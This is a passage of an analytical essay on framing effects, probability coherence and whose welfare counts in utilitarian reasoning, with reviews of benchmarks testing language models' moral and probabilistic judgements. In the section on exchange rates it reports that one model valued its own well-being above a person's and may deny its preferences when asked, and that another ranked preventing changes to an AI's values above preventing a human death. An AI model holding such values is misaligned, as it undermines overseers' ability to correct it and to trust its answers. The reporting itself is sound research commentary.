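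Thorstad thinks developers should try to reduce biases such as framing effects, but this has proved difficult. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, which helped only modestly. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added instructions warning three models about particular biases. The warnings greatly reduced a tendency to choose the first option, but slightly worsened a group of judgement biases that includes anchoring and base-rate neglect.

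### Errors outside the list

Language models' preference for the first option is a reason to look beyond the best-known human biases. The three models Huang and colleagues tested chose the first answer to opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. The order of options also affects people's choices, but Huang and colleagues attribute the models' preference to how developers train them.

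In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not compare them with people. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. GPT-5.4's added up to 110% on average and Claude Opus 4.6's to about 95%. Fourteen models went over 100% and two, both from Anthropic, fell short.

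Cho and Koshiyama call the fourteen models optimistic and the two pessimistic, but their score doesn't justify those labels. The score is the sum of a model's two answers minus 100, so it would be the same if the model swapped its figures for success and failure. A nonzero score indicates incoherence, the same fault that let a bookmaker profit from the agent who was 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain.

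They also compared nine Llama and Qwen models before and after the later stages of training. The sum rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models. Learning from human text can't by itself explain these changes, because the models had already learned from it before those stages.

Cho and Koshiyama tested five of the models on two further rules of probability. The models broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of tests, whereas most of Tversky and Kahneman's students broke it in the Linda problem. But when the evidence for an outcome became stronger or weaker, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of tests. Some of these errors may be noise, since two nearly equal estimates can easily come out in the wrong order. Still, testing only for the conjunction fallacy would have missed this larger problem.

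Developers can test for such errors without knowing whether people make them. They can ask a model about an event and its opposite, strengthen the evidence, or reverse the order of the options, and check whether the answers change only as they should. Tests for human biases are still useful, because models anchor and many respond to framing. But a medical AI could answer the Linda problem correctly and still estimate a 60% chance that a patient has cancer and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that the same patient doesn't.

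## How a utilitarian verdict depends on whose welfare is counted

An AI with perfectly consistent probabilities can still reach opposite verdicts on the same policy, depending on whose welfare it counts and how much weight it gives each being. In the dam example, counting the villagers as well as the town changed the total from +200 to −50. Most policies affect more than two groups, some of which are hard to compare.

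Suppose a policy would change the welfare of citizens by +100, of foreigners by −60, of animals by −80 and of people not yet born by −30.

| Who counts | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 100 | +100 |
| All living people | 100 − 60 | +40 |
| Living people, and animals at a weight of 0.3 | 100 − 60 − 0.3 × 80 | +16 |
| The same, and future people | 100 − 60 − 24 − 30 | −14 |

All four totals are correct, so rechecking the arithmetic won't show which one to act on. The weight given to animals' welfare can also reverse the verdict by itself. If w is that weight, the total for living people and animals is 40 − 80w, which is positive if w is below 0.5 and negative if it is above. Including future people makes the total 10 − 80w, which changes sign at 0.125. Someone who is sure only that w is between 0.2 and 0.4 should therefore approve the policy if future people don't count and reject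 it if they do.

A weight of 0.3 can mean two things. If the 80 measures the animals' loss on a scale of what such animals can feel, and they can feel only 30% as much as people, the weight converts their loss into human units. This conversion is an estimate of a fact, although a difficult one. But if the 80 is already in human units, the weight reflects a moral judgement that an animal's suffering matters less than equal suffering in a person.

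### Total and average welfare

Some policies change how many people there will be. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10, and a policy would add another 100 people with a welfare of 4 each, without affecting the first 100. The added people would have lives worth living. Total welfare would rise from 1,000 to 1,400, but average welfare would fall from 10 to 7. A utilitarian who maximizes the total should favour the policy, and one who maximizes the average should oppose it.

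Both versions have consequences that most people dislike. On the total view, 200,000 people with a welfare of 0.01 would be better still, since their total is 2,000. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids it, but implies what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one miserable person, with a welfare of −10, to the original 100 lowers the average only to 9.8. On the average view, creating that person is therefore better than creating 100 people whose lives are worth living.

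Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, review several attempts to do better. One is to subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. With a threshold of 5, the 100 new people lower the total by 100 and the miserable person lowers it by only 15, so this approach also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Another is to count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The 100 extra people then make no difference, but this makes it hard to explain why creating a miserable person would be wrong.

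The same choice affects farming. If farm animals have good lives, the total view implies that, other things being equal, there should be more of them, an argument philosophers call the logic of the larder. John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, reply that most farm animals have bad lives. Chickens make up over 99% of farmed land animals in the United States, and nearly all of them live in crowded industrial sheds, so the total view implies that there should be fewer. Some cattle may have good lives, and for them the argument still holds in theory. John and Sebo think utilitarians should nevertheless follow practical rules that include respect for animals' rights, because people who calculate case by case make too many mistakes. They admit that it is tempting to choose whichever rules give a welcome answer.

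### The social cost of carbon

Governments have to decide whose welfare to count when they put a price on climate damage. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the tons a regulation would prevent and compare the result with what the regulation costs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how American officials have switched between global and domestic estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases. A working group of federal agencies published global estimates from 2010. During President Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced them with estimates of damage to the United States alone. Under President Biden, the government went back to the working group's global estimates in 2021, and the EPA published higher ones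 in 2023.

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2019 | United States | 7% | $1 |
| EPA, 2019 | United States | 3% | $8 |
| Working group, 2021 | World | 2.5% | $89 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2.5% | $140 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 1.5% | $380 |

The 2019 figures are in 2016 dollars. The later ones are in 2020 dollars and are for emissions in 2030.

A regulation that costs $40 for each ton of emissions it prevents fails a cost-benefit test if the damage from a ton is valued at $8, and passes if it is valued at $89. The two figures differ in whose losses they count and also in their discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as 12 cents at 7%, $5.20 at 3% and $22.56 at 1.5%. The rates behind the two figures differ by only half a percentage point. In the 2023 estimates, lowering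 the rate by a full point multiplies the cost by 2.7, so half a point is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap, especially as the 2019 estimates came from models similar to the working group's. Most of the gap probably comes from leaving the rest of the world out of the $8 figure.

Choosing a discount rate is also partly a choice about whose welfare to count. One reason to discount is that people in the future may be richer, so a dollar would matter less to them. Discounting further just because a harm comes later gives future people's welfare less weight.

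Supporters of the global figure often appeal to Americans' own interests. Damage abroad can affect people in the United States, and American cuts may encourage other countries to make cuts that benefit Americans. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. An official who gave foreigners no weight could still count some damage abroad because it affects Americans, so using a global figure doesn't commit anyone to treating foreigners as equals. A global figure also isn't quite a utilitarian sum, because adding up dollars counts a $100 loss to a poor farmer the same as a $100 loss to a rich one, unless the analyst corrects for income.

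The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes the social cost as covering, in principle, all future effects of climate change, including those on farming, health, property and ecosystem services. The list doesn't mention animal welfare. The EPA concedes that leaving out a kind of damage implicitly values it at zero.

In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, sent agencies a memo on carrying out the order, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He expects agencies to need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. If a law requires them to consider emissions, he tells them to count only domestic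 effects unless the law requires more. The guidance also revoked the Biden-era figure of $190 a ton, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

Clark's main objection to dollar values is that they are too uncertain and would mislead people if agencies compared them with better-known costs. They are uncertain, but leaving the damage out of a dollar total has the same effect as estimating it at zero. A range of figures would better reflect this uncertainty.

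The White House still listed the memo as guidance to agencies in July 2026. The EPA had gone further by February, when Pillion (2026) reported that the agency had rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, a legal basis for limiting them. The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorize emission standards in response to global climate change.

### Putting animals into the sum

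Most cost-benefit analyses either ignore animals or count them only through their effects on people. An ordinary analysis of a policy that reduces lameness in pigs might include lower veterinary bills and what shoppers would pay to know that pigs are healthier, but not the benefit to the pigs themselves. Dusel and Wieck's review covers 73 publications on including that benefit.

An analyst first has to decide what welfare is. It might be pleasure and the absence of suffering, the satisfaction of the animal's preferences, or a list of goods such as health and freedom of movement. The analyst must then decide whether some species have a greater capacity for welfare than others, meaning a wider range between the worst and best lives they can have. Estimates for a chicken, with a human as 1, vary enormously:

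| Basis of the estimate | Chicken's capacity for welfare |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons, with three assumptions about how neurons relate to welfare | 0.000003, 0.0017 or 0.017 |
| Number of neurons in the cortex, from two studies | 0.0035 and 0.0038 |
| A long list of mental and emotional abilities | 0.332, with a range from 0.002 to 0.869 |

The highest figure is almost 300,000 times the lowest. Suppose better housing would raise the welfare of 1,000 hens by 10 units each, on a hen's own scale, and lower people's welfare by 1,000 units in total. If each hen unit counts as w human units, the net change is 10,000w − 1,000. This is +2,320 with a weight of 0.332, which favors the housing, and −965 with a weight of 0.0035, which counts against it.

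Researchers who use neuron counts acknowledge that the method is crude. The list of abilities from Bob Fischer's project may count the lack of an ability against an animal that doesn't need it. An animal that lives alone, for example, doesn't suffer from being unable to feel romantic love. The list may also reflect a human view of which abilities matter, since a dog might consider our poor sense of smell a serious handicap. Fischer accepts that the list may measure the variety of an animal's feelings better than their intensity.

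Some studies also use ethical weights, which reflect how much people think animals should count. Dusel and Wieck warn against discounting twice for the same reason. If an analyst has already multiplied a pig's welfare by 0.3 because pigs feel less, applying an ethical weight of 0.3 that people chose for the same reason would reduce the combined weight to 0.09.

Animals don't spend money, so we can't directly measure what they would pay for a better life. Researchers have proposed measuring how much feed an animal will give up for something else it wants, but the policy studies in the review had not yet used data from such experiments. An alternative is to measure the well-being of people and animals on a common scale that doesn't use money, but Dusel and Wieck report that practical policy evaluations don't yet do this.

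### Whether utilitarianism fixes its own scope

Many utilitarians would deny that we can choose whose welfare to count. Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Henry Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, meaning any being that can feel pleasure or pain. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer compared speciesism, or giving less weight to the interests of other species, with racism. On their view, a utilitarian calculation that leaves out animals or foreigners is mistaken.

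A fish can still count for less than a chimpanzee in some decisions if it feels less and so has less to lose. Singer could therefore accept a weight of 0.3 if it converts animal welfare into human units, but not if it discounts equal suffering. If the animals' loss of 80 in the first example is already in human units, its weight is 1, and the policy scores −40 before counting future people.

The argument for equal weights is that pain is bad because of how it feels, which doesn't depend on the sufferer's species, nationality or date of birth. This is a good moral argument, but the formula can be calculated just as well with other weights. Singer could say that a government that counts only its citizens isn't utilitarian. He would be right by the usual definition, but that wouldn't give an official who never claimed to be a utilitarian a reason to become one.

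Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought it acceptable for people to favour human beings because they are human. In his essay *The Human Prejudice* he imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought anyone who accepted their reasoning and helped them would be betraying the rest of us, and that we could fairly ask which side they were on. Peter Singer replied that people ask the same question in ethnic and religious conflicts to silence anyone who objects to an injustice.

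Singer's reply seems right about the question, though Williams could answer that some loyalties are better than others. Even if some loyalty to humans is justified, that doesn't determine whether the weight given to an animal's welfare should be 0.5 or 0.005. It also isn't clear how Williams's argument applies to an AI, because his reason for favouring humans is that we are human, and an AI is not. Its designers might still build it to favour humans, but they would have to defend that as their own choice.

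In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees, so equal harms can count differently depending on who suffers them. Dusel and Wieck describe his example of a mouse and a person who are both drowning and have the same interests at stake, such as avoiding equally intense pain. Few people would toss a coin to decide which to rescue, and Kagan takes this to support giving the person's interests more weight.

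Kagan's example is hard to imagine as he describes it, because a drowning person normally has much more to lose. People may still be thinking of the decades of life the person would lose, in which case their judgement is compatible with Singer's view. Also, if status depends on mental abilities, a being whose abilities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a mouse's would presumably count for more than we do, and people who like Kagan's view of the mouse may not like that.

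### Whether most people's preferences support a weight

People tend to favour their own species. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which most adults would save a human stranger over a chimpanzee, even if the human was no more intelligent. This finding supports giving human welfare extra weight only if we add a premise linking how people do value welfare to how it should be valued.

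One possible premise is that the judgements people keep after reflection are evidence of what matters. But the preference for humans is open to a debunking argument, since groups whose members help each other tend to do well whether or not they deserve priority. In the research that Jotautaitė and colleagues use for comparison, children aged five to nine favoured humans over dogs and pigs much less than adults did. Adults may have learned a good reason that children don't know, or a prejudice, and the survey doesn't show which.

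Choosing whom to survey about whose welfare counts is itself a choice about whom to include. A poll of citizens about how much foreigners' welfare should count leaves out the foreigners, and nobody can poll animals or people who don't exist yet.

A utilitarian can defend some partiality while still counting everyone's welfare equally. Parents usually know what their children need, and governments know more about their own citizens than about foreigners. If everyone looks after those they know best, total welfare may be higher than if everyone tries to help the whole world. This argument works only for groups that have somebody to look after them, so it supports leaving foreigners to their own governments much better than it supports ignoring animals or future generations.

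### Exchange rates in language models

Language models seem to give different weights to different lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. They showed each pair in both orders and then found the utilities that best fitted the choices, using the formula

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

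Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the standard deviation of that utility, and Φ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have a σ of 0.5, the model is expected to choose x about 92% of the time. These utilities fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

For lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to different numbers of people saved:

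U(N) = a × ln N + b

Suppose a model's utility for N lives in a country is a ln N + b, where a is 1 for both Japan and the United States and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, one Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American ones. "Utility Engineering" found roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. It also found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. According to the paper, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

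The method can make a small preference look very large. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.5, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1 but about 12 when a is 0.2. A low value of a means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, which would be a serious fault but a different one from valuing one Japanese life as much as twelve American lives.

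The exchange rates may also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models choices among 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

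For six of seven world regions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts. A developer who tested only those other contexts would have missed the problem.

These results give good reason to distrust any single exchange rate, but they don't refute the finding about Japan. Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives. Even if a rate of 10 to 1 fell by a factor of 2.47, it would still be about 4 to 1. Comparing the largest of five ratios with the smallest also captures some random variation as well as the effect of context.

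Such utilities may not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between language models' utilities and their behaviour.

### How models treat animals

Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already tried on people. In one set, two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. The models nearly always chose to save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than adult participants did. The models may have been adding up lives, with each animal's counting for less than a hundredth of a human's, or they may have been following a rule that humans always come first.

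Another set of dilemmas is evidence against such a rule. In these, a human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental abilities, people still favoured the human, but all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee had the greater abilities, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two were neutral.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. The models were told that both patients could suffer equally, so this weighting looks closer to Kagan's view than to Bentham's. But the descriptions emphasized mental ability, and a model might have given weight to any trait emphasized in the same way.

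Mental capacity can't easily explain how the same team's models wrote about killing animals. When asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, four models wrote neutral or approving text 59% of the time. They refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs are not obviously less mentally capable than dogs, but people in Western countries eat pigs.

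A model's answers about animals may not match what it does when given a task. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For example, a customer in Seville might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle, and the model would choose from a list that included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a cathedral tour. On average, 65% of the options were harmless, and no model booked a harmless one more often than random choice would. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19% of the time.

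Comparing the models with random choice is misleading because Brazilek and colleagues designed each request so that the harmful outing matched it best. A model that gave animal welfare no weight and tried only to please the customer would choose that outing every time. Some models may have given animal welfare a little weight, but not enough to override the request.

When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affect, the same models' share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently recognize the harm, so a company's description of itself can greatly affect how often they avoid it.

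The models' choices also varied in ways that the amount of animal suffering does not easily explain. Models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they were more likely to avoid activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity (a rank correlation of 0.58). The figure is rough because there were so few scenarios, but if it is right, the models' choices depend partly on how much people have already debated the treatment of the animals involved.

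Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly, such as by copying those of a citizens' assembly. In their experiment, a language model simulated the assembly's members using profiles drawn from US census data. Training on the assembly's choices reduced the model's political bias. But the simulated members were all living Americans, so foreigners, animals and future people counted only as far as the members cared about them.

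## Whether the wording of a choice may change the right answer

A utilitarian's verdict can change when they start counting the welfare of foreigners or animals, because there is more welfare to add up. Rewording a choice adds no welfare to the sum, so a verdict that changes with the wording needs a different defence.

The best-known test is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to two groups of students. A disease will probably kill 600 people, and the government must choose between two programmes. One has a certain result and the other is a gamble. Each group read a different description of the same programmes:

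| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% of 152 |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% of 155 |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die. The gamble's expected number of deaths is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600, which is also 400. A utilitarian who counts every death equally therefore gets the same expected total for both programmes under both wordings. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives might still prefer the certain option, but should then prefer it whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths.

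This reasoning relies on invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman call it "normatively essential but descriptively invalid", meaning that rational choice requires it but people break it. They argue that this happens because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" makes the outcomes look like gains, which people prefer to have for certain, and "die" makes them look like losses, which people will gamble to avoid.

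A single student might be excused for letting a word decide between the two programmes, on the grounds that they are tied and this does no harm. But if a health minister chose this way, the official who drafted the briefing would in effect be making the decision.

### What readers take the words to mean

The psychologist David Mandel doubts that most people in these experiments are irrational, because "200 people will be saved" may mean that at least 200 will be saved. Suppose readers of the "saved" version guess that the true figure is about 250. They then expect 350 deaths from the certain option and 400 from the gamble, so the certain option is better. If readers of the other version take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400 and guess 450, the gamble is better. Both groups have chosen correctly, given what they think the sentences mean.

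Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes an experiment in which participants chose between similar options for 600 people in a war zone and then said how they had read the number. Of the participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only the "at least" group showed the framing effect. But participants gave their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the one that justified their choice.

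Researchers have tried to settle the matter by adding the word "exactly", with conflicting results. Mandel did this in two experiments published in 2014, and the framing effect vanished. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson made the same change to check his finding and still found the effect.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe every outcome in full, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this with 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about people, crops, money and animals. With the usual descriptions, 23.8% chose the gamble when the outcomes sounded like gains and 47.5% when they sounded like losses. With full descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap fell from about 24 percentage points to 10, so missing information seems to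 explain more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

DeKay's results also show that people's choices can depend heavily on which facts a description omits. In the terms of the disease problem, 11.3% of participants chose the gamble after reading only that the certain option would save 200 people and that the gamble had a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Among those who read that the certain option would not save 400 people and that the gamble had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 62.0% chose the gamble. Both descriptions referred to saving people, and neither mentioned dying. A machine that summarizes options for someone could therefore strongly influence the choice without using a loaded word or stating anything false.

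Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offer a different defence, which works even when readers take every number as exact. Two logically equivalent descriptions can tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose their words at random. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup. They were more likely to pick the cup that had started full when asked for the half-empty one. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably infer that the cup used to be fuller.

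Likewise, a surgeon who says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, may be hinting that 10% is a high rate for this operation. A patient who becomes more cautious has responded to evidence. But the hint should stop mattering once the patient knows the usual death rate. If the surgeon's wording still changes the decision after that, Sher and McKenzie's argument no longer justifies the change.

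### Valuing one act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a person can know that two descriptions fit the same act, learn nothing from either, and still rationally value the act differently under each. His best case, in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet can't sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

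Bermúdez doesn't think this is confusion, because each description draws attention to important values that the other obscures. Someone who insisted on a single neutral description might overlook some of these values.

The main reply to Bermúdez is that a full description of the act includes both features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying Artemis and saving the expedition is worth 6 to Agamemnon and killing his daughter is worth −10. The sacrifice then scores −4 whatever he calls it, and he should refuse if refusing scores more than −4. If he can't settle on the numbers, he hasn't made up his mind, which is different from having two conflicting rational preferences. Bermúdez could answer that there are no fixed numbers, because how much each feature matters to Agamemnon depends on how he sees the act.

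That may be a fair description of a hard choice, but Agamemnon still has to do one thing or the other. Bermúdez's argument is more convincing as advice to consider a choice under several descriptions before making it. An agent whose actions depend on how its options are described is exposed to something like the money-losing swaps that threaten people with circular preferences. Suppose a software agent ranks its plans as Agamemnon does and can still change them. A trader could charge it a small fee to switch to "following the order", describe the same plan as "harming the client", and charge it again to switch back.

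### Moral judgements that shift with the wording

The economist Thomas Schelling found a similar conflict in his students' views about tax. He asked whether the tax reduction for having a child should be larger for rich families than for poor ones, and they thought this was plainly unfair. He then had them imagine that the standard tax bill assumed a family had children and that couples without children paid a surcharge. He asked whether poor childless couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones, and the students thought that was unfair too.

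Some invented figures show why they can't have both:

| | Tax with no child | Tax with one child | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer couple | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Richer couple | $20,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |

The last column is both the reduction for having a child and the surcharge for not having one. The students' answer about reductions implies that the richer couple's figure should be no larger than the poorer couple's, but their answer about surcharges implies that it should be larger, so no tax system can satisfy both.

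Kahneman later took this puzzle as a sign that moral feelings attach to descriptions, with no underlying view about the tax. That seems too strong. Both answers express a concern for poorer couples, which a government could meet by lowering their taxes whether or not they have children. It is a mistake to express that concern through the difference between two bills, because the difference is a benefit or a burden depending on which bill is treated as the baseline. Asking how much each of the four households should pay avoids this problem.

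Training in philosophy doesn't seem to protect people from such effects. In a study published in 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and several trolley cases. The wording of the disease problem and the order of the trolley cases affected the philosophers as much as they affected other academics. Making participants wait and think about other ways to describe the case didn't help, and neither did expertise on the issues in question. In an earlier study by the pair, the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles philosophers accepted afterwards.

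That earlier finding is awkward for anyone who derives the standard for reasoning from reflective equilibrium. If a person's principles depend on which case they happened to read first, the equilibrium they reach may depend on it too.

Some critics conclude, much as debunking arguments do, that moral intuitions are worthless as evidence. But how much evidence an intuition provides depends on how often the wording decides it. In the disease problem, the two groups' choices differed by 50 percentage points, so the wording must have decided the choice for at least half of such people. In DeKay's fully described choices, that minimum is only about 10%.

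When the wording of a question pushes people towards one answer, that answer becomes weaker evidence of what is right, but the opposite answer does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the wording of a moral question makes people answer "yes" in half of cases, whatever the right answer is. In the other half they use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. People will then answer "yes" 50% + 40% = 90% of the time if "yes" is right, and 50% + 10% = 60% of the time if it is wrong. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that "yes" is right by only 1.5, compared with 4 if the wording had no influence. But people answer "no" 40% of the time when "no" is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, so a "no" still multiplies the odds that "no" is right by 4.

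Intuitions that stay the same under different wordings can therefore still serve as evidence. Developers who train a machine on human judgements could collect such intuitions by asking each person the same question in two wordings. They would need to leave time between the two, because people who see both at once may match their answers just to look consistent.

### Reworded dilemmas in language models

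Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You could be asked "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call and not help?" Someone who prefers to do nothing would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Language models tend to answer "no" to both, which is contradictory.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first study tested 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). A second study, with another 474 people, used reworded versions of the dilemmas, and a third used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts.

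People's answers to the Reddit conflicts differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the same decision was worded as a "yes" or a "no", according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. So did the models when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

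These two biases should be judged differently. Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, or that abandoning people one already helps is worse than not starting to help. On such views, the right answer may depend on whether an option involves acting, which is a fact about the case. A utilitarian would disagree unless acting changed the consequences. But no moral theory makes it right to answer "no" both to a decision and to its opposite.

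The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without this training didn't, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. This suggests that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant can create the biases, although the evidence is limited to one family of models.

Newer models have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action and others whether it opposed it. The bias is

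b = p(yes) − p(no)

where p(yes) is how often the model supports a course when "yes" means support, and p(no) is how often it supports the same course when "no" means support. A consistent model scores 0.

With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when the question listed "yes" before "no", and −0.49 when it listed "no" first. The average of the two scores, −0.70, measures the model's bias against the word "yes". Half the difference between them, 0.21, measures its bias toward whichever word came last. Huang had fewer usable answers for this model than planned, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the bias in its answers is clearly large.

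GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed this test, with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to answer that it approved of a course of action and, when asked separately, that it opposed the same course. A bias towards affirmative verdicts and a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out in the ordinary questions. The neutral labels might instead have created the effect, but it appeared with several different sets of them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers.

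Reasoning before answering helped in some cases, bringing Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero and reducing Luna's preference for affirmative verdicts from 0.42 to 0.22. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. In 97.5% of these answers the model chose one course, and its decisions agreed well with its separate ratings of how acceptable each course was. The wording mattered most where those ratings were nearly equal. So when a model's answer changes with the wording, the model may have no strong preference between the courses.

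Experimenters don't always manage to reword a question without changing it. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always live, and people who choose B die if B is in the minority. In one version, Wang and Zhang told the model that it would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half of people did. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials. In the other version, they told the model that everyone would survive if most people chose B, and models chose B in 68.8% of trials.

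Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but the version that models answered with A never mentions what happens to anyone else or states that B-choosers live if they are in the majority. A model has to work out that choosing B could help save other people. The result is still a warning to anyone who writes instructions for such systems, but these omissions make it weaker evidence that the models are irrational. It also doesn't show that one wording made them more moral, since nobody dies if everyone chooses A either.

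The benchmark in *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It tests nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robotics, and gives credit for a case only if a model answers every version correctly. In one case, a customer wants to sue a large chain and asks how to file the claim. The correct answer to "Is this a courts question?" is "yes", but it becomes "no" when the question adds "based on" the customer's dissatisfaction with a shop that has closed. That addition changes the question to whether a particular reason supports the classification.

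The strict scoring also makes low scores hard to interpret. Each text case has at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that got 95% of them right, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all 54 correctly only about 6% of the time (0.95⁵⁴). Near-zero scores could therefore come from occasional mistakes unrelated to framing.

### Telling a rewording from a new question

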